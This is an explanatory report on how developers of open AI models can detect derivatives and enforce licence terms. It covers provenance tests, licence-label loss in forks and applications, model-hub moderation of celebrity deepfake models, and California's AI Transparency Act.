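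A tokenizer comparison is somewhat stronger. Many services report how many tokens a request used, so a tester can send the same odd strings, such as rare names and broken code, to two services and compare the counts. If the counts match on hundreds of strings, the tokenizers are almost certainly the same. But developers can reuse another company's tokenizer in their own models, so Du's test was good support for the name Fynn had found but would not have proved the case alone.

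If the suspect's weights are public, a tester can compare them directly with the original's. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately normally end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Suppose Alder computes the correlation between a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights from Heron and the matching grid from a suspect. For unrelated grids this should be close to zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√(4,096 × 4,096), or 0.00024. For Heron-Casual it would be close to 1. Bo could disguise the model by reordering its internal units, which moves the weights without changing the answers, so a tester has to match up the units first.

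Alder could also plant a fingerprint before release by training Heron to give a particular strange reply to a secret phrase. It could later send the phrase to any chatbot and look for that reply. This works without access to the chatbot's weights, but further training can weaken or erase the trained reply, and someone who discovers the phrase can remove the reply deliberately.

### A provenance test, step by step

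A provenance test looks for similarities that nobody planted. It is useful when Alder can send questions to Cobalt's writing assistant but cannot inspect the file behind it. A simple version works like this:

1. Alder writes 1,000 unfinished sentences that could continue in several ways.
2. It records the word that Heron considers most likely to come next in each.
3. It asks several models that have nothing to do with Heron to complete the same sentences, and counts how often they choose Heron's word. This gives a baseline.
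4. It puts the sentences to Cobalt's assistant and counts again.
5. If the assistant agrees with Heron much more often than the baseline, Alder concludes that the two are related.

Suppose unrelated models choose Heron's word half the time. On 1,000 sentences, each would agree with Heron about 500 times, with a typical deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. Alder calls a model related if it agrees at least 540 times. The next table shows how often this test would link different models to Heron. The agreement rates are invented for illustration, and the last column is calculated from them.

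| Model behind the assistant | Agreement with Heron | How often the test links it to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 50% | 0.6% (false alarms) |
| Heron-Casual as Bo published it | 62% | Almost always |
| Heron-Casual after much more training | 54% | 51% |
| Heron-Casual after very heavy retraining | 52% | 11% |

Further training raises the share of missed derivatives from almost nothing to about half, and then to 89%. Alder can compensate by using more sentences. With 10,000 sentences and a threshold of 5,125, the false alarm rate stays the same, but the test detects even the most heavily retrained version 93% of the time.

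Asking more questions doesn't correct a wrong baseline. The calculation assumes that every unrelated model agrees with Heron exactly half the time, but real models would vary. One trained on much the same web pages might agree 54% of the time even though its developers had never used Heron. A longer test would then only make Alder more certain of a false accusation. Alder also has to be careful when it tests many models, because even with a perfect baseline, testing 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 60 false alarms.

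Cobalt can make the test harder, perhaps unintentionally. Its assistant probably adds hidden instructions to each request and edits the reply, and both would change the final wording.

### Recognising a forbidden use

All these tests need a file to examine or a service to query. If Dana runs Heron-Casual on a laptop, Alder has neither. Even if Alder has proved beyond doubt that Heron-Casual comes from Heron, and knows from the hub that thousands of people have downloaded it, it can't tell from a download whether the model will be used to write poems or fake comments.

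Alder could start by checking the comments for an output watermark, a hidden pattern in generated text that could connect them to Heron. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and slightly favours one of them. An unwatermarked comment of 200 words would have about 100 words from the favoured half, give or take about 7. If Alder found 130, it could be fairly sure that the text carried its watermark.

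But Dana chooses the laptop's software and can use a program that skips this step. Alder could instead try to train the pattern into Heron's weights, but Bo's fine-tuning might weaken it. Henderson and Lemley note that many people doubt whether anyone can reliably label AI-generated content.

A surviving watermark would show that a version of Heron probably wrote the comments, but not who ran the model or why. Many behavioural-use clauses depend on those facts, such as whether the user meant to deceive people or had consent. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, which can look identical to a harmless one. Dana's log of the neighbour's movements is even harder to discover, because only Dana needs to see it.

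Hosting a model makes breaches easier to detect but does not guarantee detection. OpenAI has found foreign influence campaigns among the users of its own systems, where it can review account activity. Such monitoring may involve reading confidential material. Companies also do not check for everything they forbid. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice although their developers' terms prohibited professional advice.

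### Who has a reason to act?

A company that breaks a commercial term usually has a public product and enough money to be worth pursuing. It may also want good relations with the developer, for example to get help with the next model. The developer can hope for payment or publicity from enforcing the term. This helps explain why Moonshot's staff complained so quickly about Cursor, and why Moonshot is prepared to argue with three of the world's largest cloud providers about how to count tokens.

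How much a developer cares about commercial terms depends on how it earns its money. TMTPost contrasts Moonshot with Z.ai, which made 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own platform and programming interface. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, hoping that people who try the model elsewhere will eventually become its customers. A developer earns nothing from other companies that host its model unless its terms entitle it to a share. MiniMax goes further than Moonshot by requiring even small commercial users of its M3 model to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send the company a one-time notice. These notices give MiniMax a list of users it would otherwise have to find itself.

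Developers also have a motive to object when a rival trains a model on their output, and governments may take up their complaints. In July 2026 the US government was investigating allegations that Moonshot had improperly used output from Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, and had trained it on restricted Nvidia chips (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*). Moonshot denied copying Fable and attributed K3's performance to its own design changes, according to iFeng. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting could do Moonshot far more damage than a claim for breach of contract, but it is a trade measure and would not make Anthropic's terms easier to enforce in court.

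Developers rarely gain comparable rewards from enforcing behavioural-use clauses. If Alder took action against Dana, it would pay for an investigation, recover little or nothing, and reveal to the public that its model had helped to deceive a town. The residents whose voices Dana imitated have a much better reason to act, but Alder's licence gives them no legal claim. A public prosecutor may have a motive and a law to use, as in San Francisco.

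Developers have some interest in preventing harm, because a scandal can hurt their reputation or bring stricter laws. But they can get some protection from these risks just by publishing rules. When a US agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect people's rights and safety, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited, which it could do whether or not it had enforced the policy.

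## Why do forks escape licence terms, and how often does it happen?

A fork can lose its licence terms long before a developer has to decide whether to enforce them. Researchers have traced licence labels, the licence names in a repository's metadata, across hundreds of thousands of models and applications, and found that labels for restrictive licences often disappear along the way. It is less clear how often this breaches the licence.

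### Six ways to escape

The table applies the four tests of enforceability to six things that can happen to Heron. For each, it lists the first test that fails, though others may fail later.

| What happens | In Heron's case | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The label disappears | Bo leaves the licence field empty | Reach: Cobalt gets no notice of the terms |
| Another label replaces it | Bo uploads Heron-Casual under the MIT licence | Reach: Cobalt gets notice of the wrong terms |
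| Someone merges models under different licences | Bo averages Heron with a model that has conflicting terms | Remedy: there may be no label that satisfies both licences |
| Someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs | Bo trains a small model on a million of Heron's answers | Detection: the new model contains none of Heron's weights |
| The fork's author is anonymous or abroad | "Bo" is only an account name | Standing: Alder has nobody it can practically pursue |
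| Copies have already spread | Bo deletes the page, but Cobalt keeps the file | Remedy: the deletion changes nothing for Cobalt |

Relabelling, which researchers also call licence drift or licence laundering, means dropping or replacing a model's licence label. A careless company will use the model in either case, but the difference matters to a careful one. Cobalt's lawyers should hesitate if Heron-Casual has no licence, because copyright normally stops people from copying a work without permission, but they will probably approve it if it has an MIT label.

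Merging models can create licence conflicts that no label would fix. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) mapped 908,449 Hugging Face models that had a declared parent or derivative, and found 28,392 that descend from more than one original model. One of these, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT, lists three parents but has 19 ancestors. The ancestors' licences include Meta's terms for Llama 3, a ban on commercial use, and a share-alike clause, which requires derivatives to carry the same licence. People can obey two lists of forbidden uses at once, but a share-alike clause does not allow Meta's extra terms. To avoid that conflict, the model's author would have had to leave out one of the ancestors.

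Distillation, or training on a model's outputs, is the hardest route to detect, because comparing weights does not reveal it. Chae and colleagues add that nobody has settled which models built from outputs count as derivatives, so the licence may not cover them. Counts of distilled models are also unreliable. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found only 547 models in lineages where uploaders had declared distillation alone. A classifier that predicted the missing entries from configuration files and tags raised this to 5,023, but it was wrong about one time in six when tested, so much of the increase may be error.

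A licence can be hard to enforce against an anonymous author, even one who is bound by it and has plainly breached it. One of the ancestors in the merge above came from an account called Undi95, and that name alone doesn't identify anyone to sue. If Bo used a nickname, Alder would first have to persuade the hub or a court to identify the person behind it. If Bo lived in another country, Alder might also need a court there to enforce any order. Alder gave the model away, so it may have little reason to go to that trouble.

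Books3 shows how little withdrawing a dataset can achieve once others have used it. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), it contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, but by then Meta, Bloomberg and others had trained models on it and released or described them under their own terms.

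### Labels lost between models

Laufer and colleagues compared licence labels across family trees built from 1.86 million models. The parent and derivative had different licences in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. If each generation changed licence at that rate, independently of the last, about 44% of models would still have the original label after five generations (0.85⁵).

The labels tended to move from restrictive terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. Google's Gemma licence has a flow-down clause, yet when a Gemma label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and about 84% of changes ran from a licence earlier in that order to a later one.

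The 84% of changes that follow the order do not necessarily remove restrictions. MIT comes ninth, ahead of BLOOM's responsible AI licence and the general "openrail" label, so a change from MIT to either of them follows the order but adds restrictions. A change from MIT to Apache 2.0 also follows the order, and neither licence restricts use.

Han and colleagues looked for cases where a permissive licence label had replaced a restrictive one, and grouped the results by how people made the derivative.

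| Method | Parents with no licence label | Derivatives with no licence label | Links where a permissive label replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantisation | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

For every method, a derivative is more likely to have no licence label than a falsely permissive one. The loss of labels is sharpest for adapters, whose developers usually start from a well-documented model and then publish a small file with no licence.

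The last column understates the problem for developers like Alder because it gives percentages of all links, including those where the parent model had no restrictions to drop. For example, if a quarter of fine-tuned models had restricted parents, 8.05% of all links would be 32% of the links with a restricted parent.

Han and colleagues also report that 55.46% of the models they mapped had some licensing problem, mostly missing or inconsistent labels. A more useful figure here is the 119,898 models (13.2% of the total) that had lost an ancestor's restrictive terms. Losses were heavy at the first step, where about half of Gemma's derivatives lost their label, so labels do not disappear at the steady rate assumed in the five-generation calculation.

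Of the 317,133 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied, 188,976 named no licence. Where labels existed, the study found 250 distinct sequences of licences, or patterns, and 34.8% of these contained an incompatible step, such as a non-commercial licence followed by Apache 2.0. Each pattern counts once however many models follow it, so this percentage is not the share of models affected. Chains with only Apache 2.0 and chains with only MIT made up 81% of all chains but count as just two patterns. Responsible AI licences replaced by another kind accounted for 5.3% of the incompatibilities, and Llama or Gemma terms replaced by ordinary licences accounted for 19.3%.

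### Labels lost between models and applications

Model hubs show what happened to Heron when Bo republished it, but not what Cobalt did next. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into the software that uses them. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for Python programs that named them. They analysed each program's structure to check that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories. They identified the applications' licences with ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence texts.

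By the study's rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) broke the model's licence, nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced restrictive terms. AI-specific licences, such as OpenRAIL and Llama licences, accounted for 84.9% of these cases. Only 0.4% of applications using a model with an AI-specific licence had such a licence themselves.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the licence compatibility rules used. Jewitt and colleagues tried two other compatibility tables on the same links, one from the EU's licensing tool and one from an earlier study, and got 3.2% and 1.1%. Traditional compatibility tables do not cover the use restrictions in AI licences. For their own table, Jewitt and colleagues read the AI licences and concluded that an application must include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence, and most of the 35.5%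 depends on that interpretation.

The same team's July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, extended the trail back to training data. Each chain in it joins a dataset, a model trained on that dataset and an application that uses the model. Jewitt and colleagues built the chains in four steps:

1. They linked datasets to models through the training data that models declare on Hugging Face, then found GitHub applications whose code loads those models. This gave 294,012 possible chains.
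2. They removed models that only served as a base for other models and that no application used directly, which left 264,431 chains.
3. They removed chains with licence names they could not classify. The final 232,270 chains contain 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.
4. They sorted the licences into seven categories, such as permissive, copyleft, AI-specific and unknown, and checked whether each category survived from one step to the next.

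The survival rates cover 87,639 chains and exclude the 62.3% of chains in which the dataset, model or application had no known licence. AI-specific licences survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but 4.2% of the steps from model to application, where 77.9% turned into permissive licences. Permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, while no restrictive category reached 7%.

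StarCoder is the clearest case. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 7 (about 2%) kept an AI-specific label.

The 55.8% may overstate developers' willingness to pass on terms, because a team that publishes a dataset and a model together will often give both the same licence. That is different from following terms set by someone else. The counting method also gives some models a great deal of weight. The small and very popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 declares 21 training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. Because the same model and application are counted again for each dataset, it could appear in up to 34,776 chains, 15% of the total. The StarCoder figure avoids this problem because it counts each application once.

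### What a missing label proves

Suppose a programmer writes a tool that loads StarCoder and publishes the tool on GitHub under the MIT licence. The repository contains the programmer's code and a line with the model's name, but none of StarCoder's 15.5 billion weights. When someone runs the tool, it fetches the weights from BigCode's page, where users have to accept StarCoder's licence. The programmer owns the code and may release it under any licence. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the duty to pass on the use restrictions falls on people who share the model or a modified version of it, and the programmer has shared neither.

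The research code released for *The Truth Was Never Gone* also contains no weights or adapters, and its licence notes refer users to the terms of whichever base model they choose. A scan that required the code to carry every model's licence would report a conflict where there is probably none.

So the 314 StarCoder applications cannot all be counted as breaches. Some may include a copy of the weights or run the model for customers, and their owners would then have to pass on the restrictions. But a company that runs StarCoder for customers would normally pass them on in the terms of service on its website, not in its GitHub repository, so the July study could miss whether it had complied.

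Losing the label still has a practical effect, because somebody who reads only the tool's MIT licence has no reason to think that StarCoder's licence forbids malware. Jewitt and colleagues describe the labels that practitioners see, and their figures are sound for that purpose.

The figures for forks are better evidence of breaches, because someone who uploads a fine-tuned, merged or compressed model is republishing weights. Adapters are less clear, because they contain none of those weights. Han and colleagues treat their results as signs of risk, not as legal findings.

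All the studies depend on what uploaders declare. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models name their training data, so the July study leaves out developers who keep theirs secret. Developers who disclose may be more or less careful about licences than those who don't. The studies of forks also miss models whose uploaders hide their origin, so their figures probably understate deliberate evasion. If Bo erased every mention of Heron, for example, Heron-Casual would not count as a fork that had lost its licence.

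None of these researchers measured misuse. An application that dropped StarCoder's label may do nothing more harmful than complete homework exercises, and Dana could write the three hundred comments with a correctly labelled model.

### Labels with no licence behind them

A redistributed work can keep its licence label but lack the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. People who redistribute work under these licences must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

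Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, as did 96.5% of the datasets. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice naming a copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Even the fifteen organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face met both requirements for only 7 of their 462 models and datasets.

Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models with complete documents and checked whether applications kept the copyright notice. They did in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. (Many of these applications probably load the model separately, so this is not a count of breaches either.)

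The study did not cover responsible AI licences, but the habit it describes would harm them more. People know roughly what "MIT" permits without opening the text, but they have to find the text of an "openrail" licence to learn whether it forbids medical advice.

### Why people drop the terms

Many people do not know that the terms apply to them. A user called Bilibili had researched model licences but was still unsure whether StarCoder's licence restricts models fine-tuned from it, which it does, and opened a thread on its Hugging Face page titled *Is models based on StarCoder requested to open source too?*

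Even experienced developers can misunderstand licences. In *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), a study of lawyers who handle software licences, one lawyer recalled a very senior developer whose explanation of various licences was partly right but did not match their actual terms. Companies deal with this through training, lists of approved licences and a review before release. If Cobalt has such a review, it might catch a missing licence, but Bo works alone and has only the upload form.

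Fine-tuned models have the highest rate of false permissive labels, and Han and colleagues suggest another kind of mistake to explain this. Developers who have spent money and private data on fine-tuning may feel that the result is a new work that they can license as they like. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask any developers.

Some licence labels may disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated". They found these phrases only in fine-tuned models and adapters, and think the software used to make them writes the text. If that software leaves the licence field empty, thousands of uploaders will too. Changing the software could then restore more labels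 than sending warning letters would.

Tools that check licences don't yet work well for models. Programs such as FOSSology and Black Duck read the list of components that comes with ordinary software and warn about conflicts. An AI application may leave its model off any such list and name it only in a line of code. The model's training data may be named on another website, in a metadata field. Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that follows licences from the model's site to the application's. The prototype in their 2025 study could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it found between models and applications.

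In the remaining 13.6%, a new label would not have been enough. A developer who has merged a non-commercial model into a commercial product cannot comply without replacing the model, and may find this out only after months of work. Jewitt and colleagues think that developers who cannot satisfy the terms often choose a permissive label or none. A missing licence text causes a similar but smaller problem, because people downstream cannot pass on a document they never received.

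Others know the terms and ignore them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to trace a model's owner, describes people who minimally change a non-commercial model and republish it, potentially for commercial use. A permissive label can attract users, and Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action. Developers have little reason to fear legal action, given the record of enforcement.

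Nobody has measured how common each motive is. The mix matters because a reminder or a better upload form would help someone who made a mistake, just as public criticism helped Rakuten restore DeepSeek's notice. Someone deliberately evading the terms would only learn what to hide.

### The comparison with copyleft

Copyleft software licences also depend on each person passing the terms to the next, and that system has lasted for decades. The July study allows a rough comparison with AI-specific licences. Copyleft survived only 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model, compared with 55.8% for AI-specific licences, but it survived 39.0% of the steps from model to application, compared with 4.2% for AI-specific licences.

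Part of the gap between copyleft and AI-specific licences is coincidence. A programmer who chooses the GPL out of conviction, or because of another component, would appear to have preserved a copyleft model's terms. In the 2025 study, 6.3% of all application licences were copyleft and 0.2% were AI-specific. Applications built on copyleft models had a copyleft licence 25.3% of the time, about four times the general share. Applications built on models with AI-specific licences had an AI-specific licence 0.4% of the time, about twice the general share. By this measure copyleft still does better, but by much less than the raw survival rates suggest.

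Jewitt and colleagues attribute copyleft's advantage to its being native to software. Programmers expect a licence file in every project, and licence scanners look for it. In the February study, more than 95% of the models examined had no licence text, whereas in earlier research it cites, between 7% and 15% of packages in three large software collections had incomplete licence information. Even the GPL is poorly preserved between datasets and models, where these habits are weaker and it is unsettled whether a model is a derivative of its training data.

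People also go to court to enforce copyleft licences. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeal court ordered the telephone company Orange to pay substantial damages for violating the GPL, and other enforcers have pursued shops that sold products with non-compliant software. These claimants rely on copyright in code that people wrote. Book authors have a similarly clear right, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle their claims after a court held that it could lawfully train on books but not acquire and keep pirated copies. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Alder has no comparably secure right in Heron's weights.

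The licences also have different requirements. The GPL requires companies that distribute a program to provide its source code, and a customer who doesn't receive the code can complain. If Alder had the same tools and legal rights as a GPL enforcer, it could probably make Bo restore the label and make Cobalt add the ban on disinformation to its terms, but it would still have to find out what Dana wrote.

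## Can hosting platforms or legislation control the copies?

A model hub can remove Heron-Casual without holding a copyright in Heron, because it owns the website and Bo accepted its terms when opening an account. A legislature can also bind people who never agreed to any terms. Hubs and legislatures can therefore succeed where Alder's licence fails, but they would also find it hard to get a file back from Cobalt's server.

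### What a model hub can do

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image models, deal with harmful uploads. These sites make models easy to use for hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom use them for harmful or illegal purposes. Gorwa and Veale point out that a model is awkward to moderate because it can contain content and is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can watch a video that someone has complained about, but could chat with Heron-Casual for an hour without learning anything about what Dana plans to do with it.

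A hub can make people accept terms before they download a file. On Hugging Face, developers can turn this on for individual models. The site then asks visitors to log in, shows them the terms, and gives their usernames and email addresses to the developer, who can approve requests automatically or one at a time. BigCode and the Apertus developers both used such a gate. It would give Alder evidence that Bo had agreed to the licence, which Alder would need for a contract claim.

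But the gate protects only one page. Heron-Casual's page has no gate unless Bo adds one, and someone Alder refuses can look for an ungated copy.

A hub could automatically copy a model's gate and licence label to its derivatives. That would help with careless uploaders, who probably account for many of the missing and mistaken labels. It would not help if Bo left the base-model field empty, but the hub could then compare the weights of Heron-Casual with those of other models of the same design. Alder can make this comparison only if it already suspects a particular file, whereas the hub holds both files and could check every upload. The hub would still have to decide what to do about a match, since a fork with the wrong label may be harmless.

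Hubs can also ban whole categories of model, delete repositories and close accounts, regardless of the model's licence. An MIT licence lets Bo share a model, but it does not require any website to host it.

### Models of real people

Image generators are a good test of these powers because a model's name often reveals its purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images of identifiable people. They started with Civitai, where uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% of the models were LoRA adapters.

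Of the hundred most popular, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Some of the people were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures count models and downloads, not images, and one downloaded model can produce thousands of images or none. The tag also does not show that a model is for sexual images, although 14.5% of the models also had the tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models for ethical reasons, so they had to infer the models' purpose from what uploaders wrote.

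They then looked more closely at a smaller group, searching both hubs for models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" (another family of open image generators) in the name. They left out rarely downloaded models and simple copies, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. The table adds up their results for the two families and shows each hub's rules at the time.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
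| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of identifiable people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Rule on real people | No content without the explicit consent of the people it represents | No mature or suggestive depictions |

About 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women. None of the descriptions the researchers examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent, so all 197 models there probably broke its rules. Hugging Face let users report models and seems to have acted mainly after complaints.

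Civitai's problem was partly the wording of its ban, which covered what visitors could see on the site, such as the sample pictures on a model's page, but did not clearly cover the model itself. An uploader could publish a model of an actress with a fully clothed sample picture, and whoever downloaded it could then make explicit images. The study's abstract says that the models violated the hubs' terms, but its more careful reading of Civitai's policy is that many of them went against the intention of the rules without breaking the letter.

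Civitai did better when it looked for forbidden models itself. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of children. The researchers acknowledge that people who want such material may share it privately. Still, the contrast suggests that Civitai could have removed many more models of adults if it had chosen to.

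Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had uploaded only one. The other half had uploaded about 96% of the models, and one account had published 975. Closing repeat uploaders' accounts, as the researchers suggest, could therefore have slowed the supply considerably.

### What happened after the rules changed

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. Payment companies can cut off a hub's income, a power that no licence gives a developer. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, whose rules already required the consent of the people depicted.

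10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) concludes that republished copies of a model remain available after a hub removes the original.

Even if a hub found and removed every copy, somebody could make the model again. According to guides cited by Hawkins and colleagues, this can take as little as fifteen minutes on a home computer, with a few dozen photographs. A takedown is more useful against a large language model, which few people could afford to train again, but only if the hub acts before many people have downloaded it.

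Removing a model from a hub can still reduce harm. Hubs offer search, ratings, sample pictures and quick downloads, and someone acting on impulse may give up if the model takes effort to find. None of these studies measured how many people gave up after a takedown and how many went elsewhere.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California has tried to keep hidden labels in place as an image generator passes from one party to the next. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the latest changes to the law by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the underlying plan. AI-generated content should be labelled as fake, much real content should be labelled as real, and large websites should display both kinds of label.

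The California AI Transparency Act requires developers to embed a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio their systems generate. This hidden, machine-readable information gives the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also offer a free tool that checks for it. Text is exempt, so Dana's three hundred comments could remain unlabelled.

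| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Developers of systems with more than a million monthly users must embed disclosures and bind their licensees |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000 takes effect, removes the user threshold and rewrites the rules for licensees |
| 1 January 2027 | Hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms must detect the hidden information and show it to users |
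| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders must let users add similar information to real recordings |

Removing the threshold greatly affects open-weight models because the Act now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that the public in California can use. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post from August 2026, gives the example of a hobbyist who uploads a version of Stable Diffusion that someone in Sacramento can download. According to the post, only a dozen or so companies were large enough to be covered by the old rule, but the new one covers the hobbyist too. The hobbyist does not have to build a checking tool, however, because the law allows people to rely on someone else's.

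It is less clear whether the hobbyist counts after publishing only an adapter, because an adapter does nothing by itself and so may not be a "system". Four fifths of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were adapters.

The Act would not forbid those models in any case. It requires machine-made pictures to be identifiable as such, and a humiliating picture of a real person can meet that requirement.

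### Can a developer take back an open licence?

The Act also makes developers enforce its disclosure rules on their licensees. In its original form, it required developers to oblige licensees by contract to keep the disclosures working. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled them had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. An early version of SB 1000 would have kept this duty and shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

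In June 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, jointly objected that open source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that people build on other people's work because they know nobody can withdraw permission later. A developer who had released a model under Apache 2.0 could not revoke the licence without breaching it. The four organisations proposed that developers should only have to tell users about good practice in their documentation, which they said the EU accepts. They added that the law already covers people who modify a system and deploy it.

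Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends copyleft, called this argument sophistry. Kühn's reply has several parts:

- The AI systems in wide public use are not free software, so the conflict is imaginary. GitHub did not name a single system that the law would keep from release.
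- Permissive licences such as MIT allow people to add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra clause about disclosures.
- The GPL already ends for anyone who violates it. It also says that people who cannot obey both the GPL and some other legal duty must stop distributing the program.

The point about free software leaves part of the objection unanswered. A model can fall short of the definition of open source AI, for example because its training data is secret, and still have an irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can add a clause to the licence for a new release, as Moonshot did with its modified MIT licence, but this cannot change the terms on which people have already received a model. And if there is a conflict, the GPL requires everyone to stop distributing, which is close to what GitHub and its allies feared.

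BigScience's irrevocable licence has the same problem, while BigCode's conditional one would be easier to fit to a law of this kind.

The legislature largely avoided the conflict in the final text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure, which lets a developer send a notice instead of ending the licence. Suppose Alder also publishes an image generator called Egret, and Bo publishes a version that leaves out the disclosures. A journalist tells Alder about it at noon on a Monday.

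1. Alder has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, to end Bo's permission to use Egret or to notify Bo of the breach.
2. If Alder sends the notice at the last moment, Bo has 96 hours, until noon on the following Monday, to repair the model or stop using it and offering it. This includes every copy and modified version. Bo also has to tell Alder which of these it did.
3. If Bo does not report back, or admits to having done neither, Alder must report Bo to the California Attorney General.

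This solves a problem that caused Alder to lose in court. Bo's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies even if nobody owns the weights and Bo never clicked to accept a licence. Alder does not have to prove a loss either, because the state brings the case.

The procedure is weaker at discovering breaches. It applies only if Alder *knows* that an *identifiable* licensee has changed the system, and the Act expressly does not require developers to monitor or investigate. Without the journalist, Alder could remain unaware of the breach and break no rule. If "Bo" is only an account name, Alder may have nobody to notify. According to the blog post, the clause will have almost no effect on people who publish weights under permissive licences. This is probably right for most users, whom the publishers never meet, but a well-known company that builds a product on the model is easy to identify.

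Only public authorities can sue. Morgan Lewis, describing the Act before the September changes, puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A thirty-day violation would cost $150,000, which could ruin Bo but would hardly affect a large company. Collecting the penalty from a hobbyist in another country would be difficult.

### The duty on hosting platforms

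From January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the disclosures. According to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a hosting platform is any website or application, of any size, from which Californians can download the source code or weights of such a system. This includes Hugging Face, GitHub and a university that keeps copies of models for its students.

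When the Act covered only developers with more than a million users, it affected few of the models on a hub. Now that there is no threshold, almost any image generator that a hub offers in California could break the rule, wherever its developer lives.

The word "knowingly" protects hubs from much of this. A hub that has never tested Bo's version of Egret can probably claim ignorance, which gives it a reason not to test. It loses that defence once it receives a detailed complaint about the model. The blog post predicts that a cautious hub will respond with a filter, a block on Californian visitors, or a rule that uploaders must declare that their models comply. Declarations would take little effort, but they would depend on uploaders, who often leave the licence field empty or fill it in wrongly.

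Hubs may also face little risk of a fine. Morgan Lewis says the state can claim the penalty from developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but does not list hubs. The blog post assumes that hubs would also pay $5,000. If Morgan Lewis is right, the Act imposes a duty on hubs without giving the state an obvious way to punish a breach.

The Act requires disclosures that are permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is technically difficult for both hubs and developers. A company that runs its own image generator can come close to meeting this requirement because every picture passes through its own software, but a developer who publishes weights cannot promise to meet it, because a downloader can remove the disclosures in the same ways they can remove a text watermark.

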